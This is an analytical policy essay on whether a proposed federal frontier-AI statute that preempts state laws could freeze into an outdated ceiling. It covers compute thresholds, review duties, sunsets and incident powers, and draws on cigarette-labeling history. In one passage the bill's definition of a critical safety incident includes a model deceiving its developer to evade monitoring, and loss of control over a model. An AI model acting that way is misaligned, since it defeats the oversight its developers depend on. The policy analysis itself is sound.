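# Keeping a Preemptive Federal Frontier AI Standard from Becoming an Outdated Ceiling

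## What federal preemption is and how a standard becomes a ceiling

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The federal government and the states can often regulate the same business. If their laws conflict, federal law prevails because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Congress has used this power in regulating drugs, banking, air travel, car safety and tobacco. It is now considering whether to use it for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Three states have passed safety laws for these models.

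Much of the argument over preemption is about what happens as a standard ages. Suppose Congress writes a sensible standard for the models of 2027 and forbids the states to add to it. If the models of 2030 pose dangers that the standard doesn't cover, the states cannot respond, and the country must wait for Congress or a federal agency to change the rule. How exposed the country is to that delay depends on the kind of preemption Congress chooses.

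### Express, field and conflict preemption

In the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer for lawmakers, Jay Sykes and Nicole Vanatko classify preemption by how Congress shows its intent. In express preemption, the text of the statute identifies the state laws it displaces. Small differences in wording can greatly change how much state law is displaced. Some statutes displace state laws "related to" a subject, which is very broad. Others displace state law only on subjects that federal rules "cover", so a state keeps its power wherever no federal rule exists. Still others forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, so a state can do little more than copy the federal requirements.

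Preemption can also be implied, which means that judges infer it from the structure and purpose of a law. In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts find no room for state regulation. The Supreme Court has put nuclear safety, alien registration and locomotive equipment in this class. Conflict preemption is narrower and applies when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to do. The Court has interpreted impossibility broadly, finding it even where a company could have asked federal officials for permission to follow the state rule or stopped selling the product.

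These categories overlap, which has surprised drafters. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the preemption clause in a federal car-safety statute did not expressly bar injury suits under state law, but it still rejected the suit because it conflicted with the federal scheme. Courts used to presume that Congress had not meant to override state law unless its purpose was clear, but in 2016 the Supreme Court dropped that presumption for statutes with an express preemption clause. If Congress wants the states to keep some power, it should therefore include a savings clause, which lists the state laws that preemption leaves alone. The effect of such a clause still depends heavily on its exact words, according to a one-page guide from Duke University (2022).

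### Floors and ceilings

Whatever its legal form, a federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The Clean Air Act is the usual example of a floor. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption*, California and Connecticut have adopted air quality standards stricter than the federal ones, while federal standards override any state's weaker ones. The law professor William Buzbee, writing after a burst of proposals for ceilings, noted in a book chapter that they had been far less common than floors (Buzbee, 2009).

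The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill on frontier models, would set a ceiling on state law in some areas. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules protecting minors and control over their own agencies' purchases.

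A federal ceiling can start out higher than existing state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the federal duties in an earlier draft by the same sponsors stronger than anything in state law. He pointed out that Illinois requires AI companies to undergo audits but gives no agency explicit power to define a proper audit, and that the companies pay their own auditors. A federal agency with rulemaking power could fix both problems. Bullock still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it might lock in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely". Comparing federal and state rules only at enactment is therefore not enough, because a federal rule that is better then could be worse three years later.

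### How a ceiling freezes

The process has four steps, and each is unremarkable taken alone.

Congress writes a law once, around the technology that exists at the time, and needs definitions and numbers to do it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model counts as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. This compute threshold is a stand-in for how dangerous a model might be, and it is a decent one only as long as dangerous abilities take that much computation to produce. If developers learn to produce the same abilities with less computation, the law will no longer cover some models that it should.

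States then lose both their existing laws and the ones they would have passed later, and Bullock considers the loss of future laws greater. He expects risks to become harder to deny as models improve, and expects states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically out of reach in 2026. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, stressed that a single federal decision-maker can replace both state regulators and state courts, which also removes the evidence that lawsuits bring to light.

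Meanwhile, frontier AI can change within months. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, with cyberattack abilities that Bullock calls unprecedented. On June 12 the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing such worries, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, Fable 5. In practice, that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access altogether. If Congress had finished a statute in March, it would have done so without knowing about either event.

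The last step is political. Changing a statute takes both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, so those who benefit from the old rule can keep it by winning at any one stage. A company facing several different state regimes also has a reason to ask Congress for a national rule and to accept duties in exchange. Once a national rule preempts the state ones, that reason is gone. The legal scholar Roderick Hills, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, defends state power on this ground. He argues that states may not be especially good regulators, but that their activity makes Congress "a more honest and democratically accountable regulator".

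The 2026 bills give his point some support. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had backed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws with almost nothing in their place. By Bullock's account, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner and won over Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts with a bill that put real duties on developers. Some of its transparency provisions came almost word for word from California's statute. Without state laws, the drafters would have had less text to copy and the two parties less to bargain over.

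There is also a serious case for preemption. A business that sells nationally can plan around one rule, and a federal agency can collect expertise that fifty legislatures cannot. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a panel in Washington on December 1 that inconsistent state requirements weigh most on small firms and may drive some services out of some states. He objected, among other things, to laws that demand age checks while restricting the personal data a company can use to make them, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The association's estimate of the savings from preemption is much weaker evidence, because it rests on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast,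 2026) reports that its chief economist estimated savings to the federal government of about $600 billion through 2035, of which some $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption.

Leaving the states free to regulate also does not guarantee that rules get stricter as the technology advances. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law based on notices to consumers. The argument that a federal ceiling freezes rules in place is based on incentives. Buzbee lists legislative inertia, outdated information and industry capture of the regulator as reasons why a sole decision-maker may go wrong. Those are good reasons for worry, but they do not establish how often ceilings have become outdated, or for how long. Answering that requires looking at ceilings that have been in place for decades.

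### Five devices against a stale standard

Lawmakers who accept a ceiling can still include ways to move it. For example, Congress can let an agency revise the numerical thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers. Sometimes the agency can change them in only one direction. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

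Periodic review is a legal duty to re-examine a rule at fixed intervals, but it usually does not require the agency to change the rule.

A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. The sponsors' June draft included one that would have ended both the freeze on state laws and the audit and transparency duties after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

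Congress can also make preemption depend on whether federal regulators act. Under coverage-triggered preemption, state law remains in force until a federal rule covers the subject. Under lapsing preemption, states regain their power to regulate if the federal agency misses a deadline or fails to keep its rule up to date.

An incident reopener requires officials to reconsider a settled rule or permission after a specified event. For an AI law, that event might be the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one.

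These devices differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts. If an agency never uses its power to revise a standard, or reviews the standard and does nothing, the old standard stays in place and the states remain barred from regulating. Under lapsing preemption, the same inaction returns the subject to the states, which gives the industry its own reason to want the agency to act. A sunset falls between the two. If it ends only the bar on state law, delay favors the states. If it also ends the federal duties, each side has something to lose, and Congress may renew the whole package without reviewing it.

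### Where things stand in December 2026

There is no federal statute on frontier models, but California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) each have one. All three require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires outside audits. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named these three laws in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) as examples of what the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause was aimed at.

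The administration has tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued throughout that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. An executive order is not a statute, so Congress is the surer route to broad preemption.

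Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, this time with no expiry date on the preemption clause. The bill was still waiting for a hearing in September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Federal preemption also faced opposition from the right, with Rep. Chip Roy of Texas calling it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

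After the midterm elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill that would turn the ceiling into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. A floor would greatly reduce the freezing problem, because states could go further than an outdated federal minimum. It would still leave the courts or an agency with the hard question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective" when it is stricter on one point and looser on another.

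A floor also has to become law, and President Trump could veto it. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw the threat of a veto as an opening for light-touch rules. A compromise that brought back the ceiling, perhaps with an expiry date, seems at least as likely as a floor alone. The June draft set the term at three years, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, has responded that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Neither he nor Butler expects a comprehensive law within the next twelve months.

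### Four questions for the older laws

American law has used all five devices, in fields as different as cigarette labels and light bulbs, and the same four questions apply to each case.

A statute may set out detailed procedures for its own revision and still be unchanged decades later.

A standard that takes ten years to change may be tolerable for warning labels but useless for a technology whose main risks shifted between April and June.

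The hardest question to answer is whether the device caused the change. Rules also change because of a court order, a scandal or a new majority in Congress, and a review that happened to be under way at the time deserves little credit. The best evidence is a change that follows directly from the device, such as a vote Congress held because a provision was about to expire, or a rule an agency issued because state law would otherwise have come back into force.

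A slow federal rule did less harm to the public when states could deal with the problem in the meantime. When they could not, the length of the delay is a fair measure of the harm a ceiling can do.

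## How the 2026 federal bills would update their own rules

The leading federal bill on frontier AI, H.R. 9925 (the FRONTIER Act), would give most of the work of keeping its rules current to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary would review one set of rules every year and the coverage thresholds every two years, and could order extra checks on the largest companies after an incident. States would lose the power to impose new obligations in three areas, with no end date.

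The duties on companies come in three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Under Secretary |
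| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months |

A company's revenue and spending matter only if it is a frontier developer. A company that spends $20 billion on AI but has never started a training run above 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the Act.

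### The yearly review

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer explains how it identifies catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Under section 3(b), the Under Secretary has 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for these frameworks and must then review the requirements at least once a year. After a review, the Under Secretary makes any updates he or she considers "necessary or appropriate".

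This leaves the outcome to the Under Secretary, who could review the rules every year, change nothing and still comply with the Act. Section 3(b) doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish the review or give reasons for leaving the rules unchanged, so critics would have little to challenge. A court can order an agency to carry out a review that Congress requires, but it can rarely dictate the result.

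The yearly duty also applies only to the framework requirements. Within the same 180 days, the Under Secretary must write rules for licensing outside assessors and criteria for deciding when a model change is large enough to require a new report, but neither has a review date.

To get a license, an assessor must explain how it will keep its methods up to date as models change, and the Under Secretary must revoke the license if new technology makes those methods obsolete. The standard assessors apply should also age fairly well. They judge whether a developer has reduced the risks of its models enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them, given how likely and how large each is. They can apply that test to a model from 2030 as easily as to one from 2026, although two competent assessors might well reach different conclusions.

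Section 4 lists nine things that a framework must cover. Large developers would have to comply with that list one year after enactment, even if the Under Secretary misses the 180-day deadline and still has not written any rules. This kind of standard, which applies automatically when an agency fails to act, is called a backstop.

Assessments of very large developers would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor with room for a new client, but the bill sets no deadline for that license. If the licensing rules came out on the last permitted day and the first license followed immediately, the assessments would not have to begin until about eighteen months after enactment. An Under Secretary who never licensed anyone could postpone them forever. States could not fill the gap with new audit requirements, because the limits on state law would apply from the day the president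 signed the bill.

### Thresholds that can only go up

Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary may "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but has no matching power to lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the decision with its basis, but no one is required to consider whether a threshold has become too high.

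The criteria for using this power to raise thresholds can also support lowering them. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and companies that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" along with inflation and training costs. Better algorithms let a developer produce the same abilities with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. An Under Secretary who wanted to lower it could argue that the criteria imply the power to do so, but that argument would probably fail because the sentence granting the power mentions only increases. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also mentions only increases.

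The sponsors' earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have let only Congress update its thresholds as they became outdated. Every year from January 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would have had to send Congress recommendations for updating the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. These recommendations could have favored covering more models or fewer. The director would also have had to identify any gaps in the center's legal powers.

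The July bill dropped this duty. The Under Secretary's annual report to Congress would contain only anonymized information about safety incidents. The bill also gave the Under Secretary the power to narrow the law's coverage, while removing the formal channel for telling Congress that coverage should expand.

### A worked example

Suppose that in 2027 a developer needs 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Suppose also that the compute needed for that ability falls by a constant factor *g* every year as training methods improve. After *t* years, the compute needed is 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ. The table uses two illustrative values of *g*.

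| Years later | Compute falls 3x a year | Compute falls 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After three years, a developer would need about 4 percent of the original compute at the slower rate and less than half a percent at the faster one. A model trained with either amount would not count as a frontier model, although it could give a novice the same help as the 2027 model.

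An ability that requires computing power well above the threshold today takes longer to fall below it, but not much longer. If it requires 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold, developers could reproduce it below the threshold in a little over two years at the slower rate. At the faster rate, they could do so in about fifteen months, before the Under Secretary would have to complete the first threshold review.

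Big companies could benefit from this too. A developer that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer, but its framework has to cover only its frontier models. It could release a smaller model with the same dangerous ability without having to report on it.

A reasonable argument for raising the thresholds is that chips get cheaper and training budgets grow, so each year more companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would be 64 times larger after three years, and a run at today's threshold would be less than 2 percent of their size. By then, ordinary commercial products might be trained with 10²⁶ operations, and a law meant for a few leading laboratories could require reports from dozens of companies whose models pose little danger.

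Which concern should carry more weight depends on whether an ability becomes less dangerous once it is common. The ability to find a certain kind of software flaw does, because after the first models that have it appear, companies can use similar models to find and fix those flaws. Help with a biological weapon stays dangerous for longer, because defenses against a new pathogen take years to build. If more developers can provide that help, there is more reason to cover them.

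The bill's definition of catastrophic risk appears to cover abilities that competing AI models already have. It excludes information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model".

The tiers also limit the burden on small companies. A startup that crossed 10²⁶ operations but spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a framework or an auditor. If too many companies fell into the middle tier, the Under Secretary could raise the spending threshold without changing the compute threshold.

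The best argument for letting the Under Secretary only raise the threshold is predictability, because a company planning a training run would know that no official could later bring it under the Act by lowering the threshold. The Constitution may also limit how much of that choice Congress can hand to an agency. Neither point explains why the bill doesn't at least require the Under Secretary to tell Congress when the threshold is too high.

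### Responding to an incident

The FRONTIER Act would react to incidents much faster than to gradual change. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in the June draft.

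The Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment of a very large developer under section 5(h). Even without an order, if the assessor concludes from new information or an unexpected ability that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must notify the Under Secretary and the company within seven days. The company has seven days to explain how it will address the problem, and the assessor has another seven to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary must receive both the explanation and the judgment within 21 days after the company receives the notice.

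This does allow findings about a particular company to be reopened, but it depends on assessors being willing to contradict their own earlier reports while the company is paying them. That is one reason the bill requires conflict-of-interest rules.

Under Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and require only a preliminary determination. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to prove that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding on the facts at that time. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

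The June draft did not include Section 8's power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Eight days after its release, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, criticized the government for having to improvise a response from laws that Congress never designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company, and urged Congress to fix the problem as soon as possible. Section 8 would answer much of that criticism by giving a company notice in most cases, a hearing and access to the courts. It would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground.

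Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an emergency order restricting a model also applies to later models that the developer trains largely on the restricted model's outputs, however little compute they use. Section 8 otherwise applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary cannot restrict a small model with no such connection. If the government discovered a dangerous model of this kind trained with 10²⁵ operations, it would have to rely on export controls and improvised measures.

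None of these powers would change a rule. After an incident, the Under Secretary could revise the framework requirements early, and would probably face pressure to do so, but no provision requires it. The emergency order could expire with the requirements unchanged.

The Under Secretary also couldn't change the definition of catastrophic risk. The Act defines it as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also lists the ways a model might contribute. The June draft's list included help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and seven weeks later the sponsors' new text added cyber weapons. After enactment, a change like that would require another act of Congress.

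### What "new" means in section 9

The scope of the ban on "new substantive obligations" in disclosure, audits and incident reporting depends on what "new" means. The bill doesn't define the word, which has at least two plausible meanings.

"New" could refer to time, in which case California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their existing frontier AI laws, but no state could add to them after the federal law took effect. It could also mean additional to the federal requirements. States could then enforce only duties that matched the federal ones, so parts of the three existing laws would become unenforceable.

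Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote that the clause is "aimed at" those three laws, which supports the second interpretation. But a sponsor's summary cannot settle a bill's meaning, and a judge who started with the ordinary sense of "new" could reasonably choose the first. The companies and the three states would probably go to court over the question.

The choice of interpretation matters a great deal for existing laws but much less for future ones. Under either interpretation, a state that recognized a new danger in 2029 could not respond with disclosure, audit or reporting duties beyond the federal ones.

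In Utah, for example, state legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew an AI bill earlier this year and plans to bring it back in the coming session. According to Keith, it would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and it would protect employees who disclose problems. If Utah passed it after the FRONTIER Act took effect, the federal ban would block the publishing and reporting requirements. The employee protection would survive, because whistleblowing isn't one of the three areas the ban covers. Fiefia accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but wants states to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 leaves states much of that authority, so his disagreement with the July bill may be narrower than it sounds.

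The savings clauses preserve states' general laws, protections for minors and purchasing rules. States may also regulate businesses and people who use AI systems, as long as they don't impose substantive obligations on developers over how they develop, train, evaluate or release a model.

Some important subjects fall outside the three areas. A state could probably make developers liable for the harm their models cause, and might be able to forbid the release of a model that fails a specified safety test. Developers could still ask a court to strike down such a law because it conflicts with the federal scheme, as Honda successfully argued in *Geier*.

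State attorneys general who chose to participate would receive incident reports and could sue companies for violating the federal rules. They would still be enforcing the federal standard, though, even if they came to think it inadequate.

A more serious problem is that the Act protects more companies from state regulation than it regulates itself. Federal duties apply only to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, but Section 9 protects any "artificial intelligence developer", which means almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. In the biological-weapons example, a developer can produce the dangerous ability with 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations by 2030. That developer would have no federal duties and could argue that the states may not impose any.

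The states would have a good argument that they could still require disclosures and audits for models below the threshold. Section 9 mostly concerns catastrophic risks, and the Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier model, so a model below the threshold cannot present one. The argument is weaker for incident reporting, because that part of section 9 refers to incidents involving "an AI model" and to "catastrophic harm", which the Act doesn't define.

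Congress could fix this with one sentence limiting preemption to models that federal rules cover, a form of coverage-triggered preemption. This would also make the one-way threshold less dangerous. Each time the Under Secretary raised it, states would regain power over the models that dropped out of federal coverage, which would give companies a reason not to push for an excessive increase.

Neither Section 9 nor any other part of the Act has an expiry date, though news reports have sometimes suggested otherwise. At the December 1 panel in Washington, Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision that Keith attributed to the "Frontier AI Act", but that provision comes from the June draft. The two are easy to confuse because *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presented the July bill as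 part of the draft's broader framework. Fiefia's complaint that three years is too long applies even more strongly to a ban with no expiry date.

### The three-year draft

The June draft would have taken more power from the states, but for less time. It would have prohibited them from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. That covers existing laws as well as future ones, so the Washington Examiner was wrong to report that the draft would not override Illinois's law and others like it.

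The ban also went beyond catastrophic risk. Saxena reported that, according to Trahan's office, it would cover a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and parts of another California law on labeling AI-generated content. The July bill would probably not affect the training-data law, because ordinary training-data summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk.

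The June draft would have ended the ban on state laws after three years, along with the transparency and audit duties, the power to write transparency rules, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation itself. The whistleblower protections would have continued. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions an expiry date only for the ban on state laws.

States would have lost their laws on the day of enactment, but developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks and get their first audits. The public would so have been sure of only two years of federal regulation in exchange for three years without state regulation. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the director's recommendations in January 2028 and January 2029 would have arrived in time to inform a decision about renewal before the end of 2029. That is a better basis for a decision than Congress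 usually has, but the first report would have covered almost nothing because the developers' first frameworks and audits were due only days before it.

An expiry date for the whole package also has drawbacks while the law is in force. Specialists might hesitate to join an office set to expire in three years, and an auditing firm might hesitate to invest in the expertise needed for a license. Companies would have reason to do the minimum in the last year if they expected Congress to let the duties lapse. Letting only the ban on state laws expire would avoid these problems. The federal duties and the office that enforces them would continue, and the industry would have to persuade Congress to renew the ban. Older statutes provide evidence of how often Congress actually reconsiders a law on its expiry date.

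State power might also have returned slowly. Because the draft forbade states to "establish" laws during the three years, a state might not have been able to pass one in advance to take effect when the ban ended. Some legislatures meet for only a few months a year, so a ban that ended in the summer of 2029 could have left their states without a new law until 2030.

People disagreed about the draft mainly because of the ban. Hendrix, editor of the news site Tech Policy Press, reported that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

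Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO objected to the ban. Rep. Ted Lieu of California and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

Sacha Haworth, who runs the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That was accurate for laws on how companies build models. Her claim that it traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing went too far. The draft preserved state laws of general application and laws on what happens once a model is in use, and it would have required audits that only Illinois requires now.

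By July the sponsors had narrowed the ban on state laws and made it permanent. Together, these changes made the law harder to keep current, because the ban still covered the areas in which California, New York and Illinois had written their frontier AI laws, and the states lost the guarantee that they could legislate there again.

### The November rework

Trahan's November outline would go a long way toward solving the problem by letting stronger state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would also widen incident reporting and give developers disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors with little human involvement. The July bill doesn't mention recursive self-improvement, and Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, wanted to add it four months after introducing the bill.

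A floor would make the one-way threshold much less harmful. If dangerous abilities spread to models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a state could cover those models itself. The outcome would depend on how the final text defines "more protective", and Trahan had not released that text by the end of November. For example, a state law might cover models above 10²⁵ operations but give developers 15 days to report an incident, where the federal law gives them 72 hours. The state law would protect the public better by covering more models, but its reporting deadline would be weaker. A court comparing the two laws as a whole might uphold the state law or strike it down. If it compared them provision by provision, the state could keep its wider coverage while the federal deadline applied to the largest models. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring the provision-by-provision comparison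 in the text.

A federal floor would not give the technology industry most of what it wants from preemption. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said at the December panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim is a harmonized national approach. His concerns include states defining AI products differently, which a floor would not prevent. Broadband Breakfast noted that the association was not one of the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July.

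Keith reported that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to identify the strongest protections in state law and match them in the federal statute, leaving courts to resolve any direct conflicts. If Congress did that, states would have little reason to add requirements at first, and companies would have something close to a single standard. If the technology then changed and Congress or the Under Secretary failed to respond, a state could act, and companies that wanted to keep a uniform rule would have to ask for a stronger federal one.

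## Cigarette warning labels from 1965 to today

Congress first required a health warning on cigarette packs in 1965, in a statute that also barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other. That ceiling is still largely in place more than sixty years later, so it shows how a federal standard ages when states may not add to it. Congress originally gave one part of the ceiling an expiry date and made the other permanent, so the two approaches can be compared within a single law.

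### The 1965 act and its expiry date

In 1964, an advisory committee to the Surgeon General reported that smoking was hazardous enough to call for remedies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then wrote a rule, to take effect on January 1, 1965, that would have required every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Several states also moved to regulate labels and advertising, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992).

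At Congress's request, the FTC postponed enforcement for six months. In July 1965, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which adopted the FTC's requirement for a warning on packs but softened the wording. Packs had to carry the sentence "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", which did not mention cancer or death. The Act barred state and federal officials from requiring any other health statement on packs, or any health statement in advertisements.

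The bar on package statements was permanent, but the bar on advertising warnings would end on July 1, 1969, three and a half years after the act took effect.

As that date approached, the FTC announced that it would restart its 1964 proceeding on warnings in advertisements. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, announced that it would consider banning cigarette commercials from radio and television. In June 1969, the California Senate passed a total ban on cigarette advertising, in print as well as on the air.

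Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which President Nixon signed on April 1, 1970. The act required a new label stating flatly that smoking "is dangerous" and banned cigarette commercials from radio and television. The FTC could not act on advertising until July 1971, and in 1972 it extended the warning to print advertisements.

The 1965 act barred states from requiring health warnings in cigarette advertisements. The 1969 act went further and barred them from regulating cigarette advertising or promotion on health grounds, with no expiry date.

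The expiry date deserves credit for the FTC's part, because the FTC could not have required warnings in advertisements while the bar lasted and went back to work just as it was ending. The date's effect on the FCC and the California Senate is less certain. The FCC wanted to remove cigarette commercials, not add warnings to them, and the 1965 act had never clearly prevented that. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1968 that the act left the FCC free to apply its fairness policy to cigarette advertising, which required stations airing the commercials to give time to the other side. The FCC might have proposed its ban without any expiry date. The California Senate might also have acted without one, because the 1965 act, as the Supreme Court later interpreted it, displaced only required warnings.

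When the expiring advertising provision forced Congress to reopen the statute, legislators also strengthened the package label, which was not about to expire. This is only one case, but it offers some support for including an expiry date in an AI law.

The terms of the 1970 renewal are less encouraging, because they gave the industry a broader ban on state action and made it permanent. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have ended its ban on state laws after three years, nearly the same period as in the 1965 act. An expiry date forces Congress to decide once, and unless the renewed law has its own expiry date, Congress may not have to decide again for a long time.

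### Four warnings and a lawsuit

In 1984, Congress replaced the single warning with four, which manufacturers had to rotate. One linked smoking to lung cancer, heart disease, emphysema and complications in pregnancy. The others concerned the benefits of quitting, harm to the fetus, and the carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke. The word "cancer" reached cigarette packs about twenty years after the FTC tried to put it there.

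Congress did not change the preemption clause. Until 2009, *15 USC 1334* provided that "no statement relating to smoking and health" other than the federal warning "shall be required on any cigarette package". It also barred any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" that was "imposed under State law" on advertising for cigarettes whose packs carried the federal label. The package clause made no exception for federal agencies, so only another act of Congress could change the words on a pack.

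Lawsuits might have achieved some of what regulators could not. Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family sued three cigarette makers under New Jersey law, and a jury awarded her husband $400,000 because one of them, Liggett, had broken promises it made in its advertising before 1966. Her estate received nothing because the jury considered her 80 percent responsible. By 1992 the Supreme Court was considering how much of such a suit the federal acts still allowed.

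The justices interpreted the 1965 and 1969 clauses differently because Congress had chosen different words. The 1965 clause concerned required "statements", so it displaced only warnings mandated by legislatures and agencies. The 1969 phrase "requirement or prohibition" was broad enough to include duties that courts enforce by awarding damages. A smoker could therefore no longer win by arguing that a company's advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings. Claims for broken promises, most kinds of fraud, and conspiracy survived. Four justices took this middle position, while three would have preserved all the family's claims and two would have barred them all.

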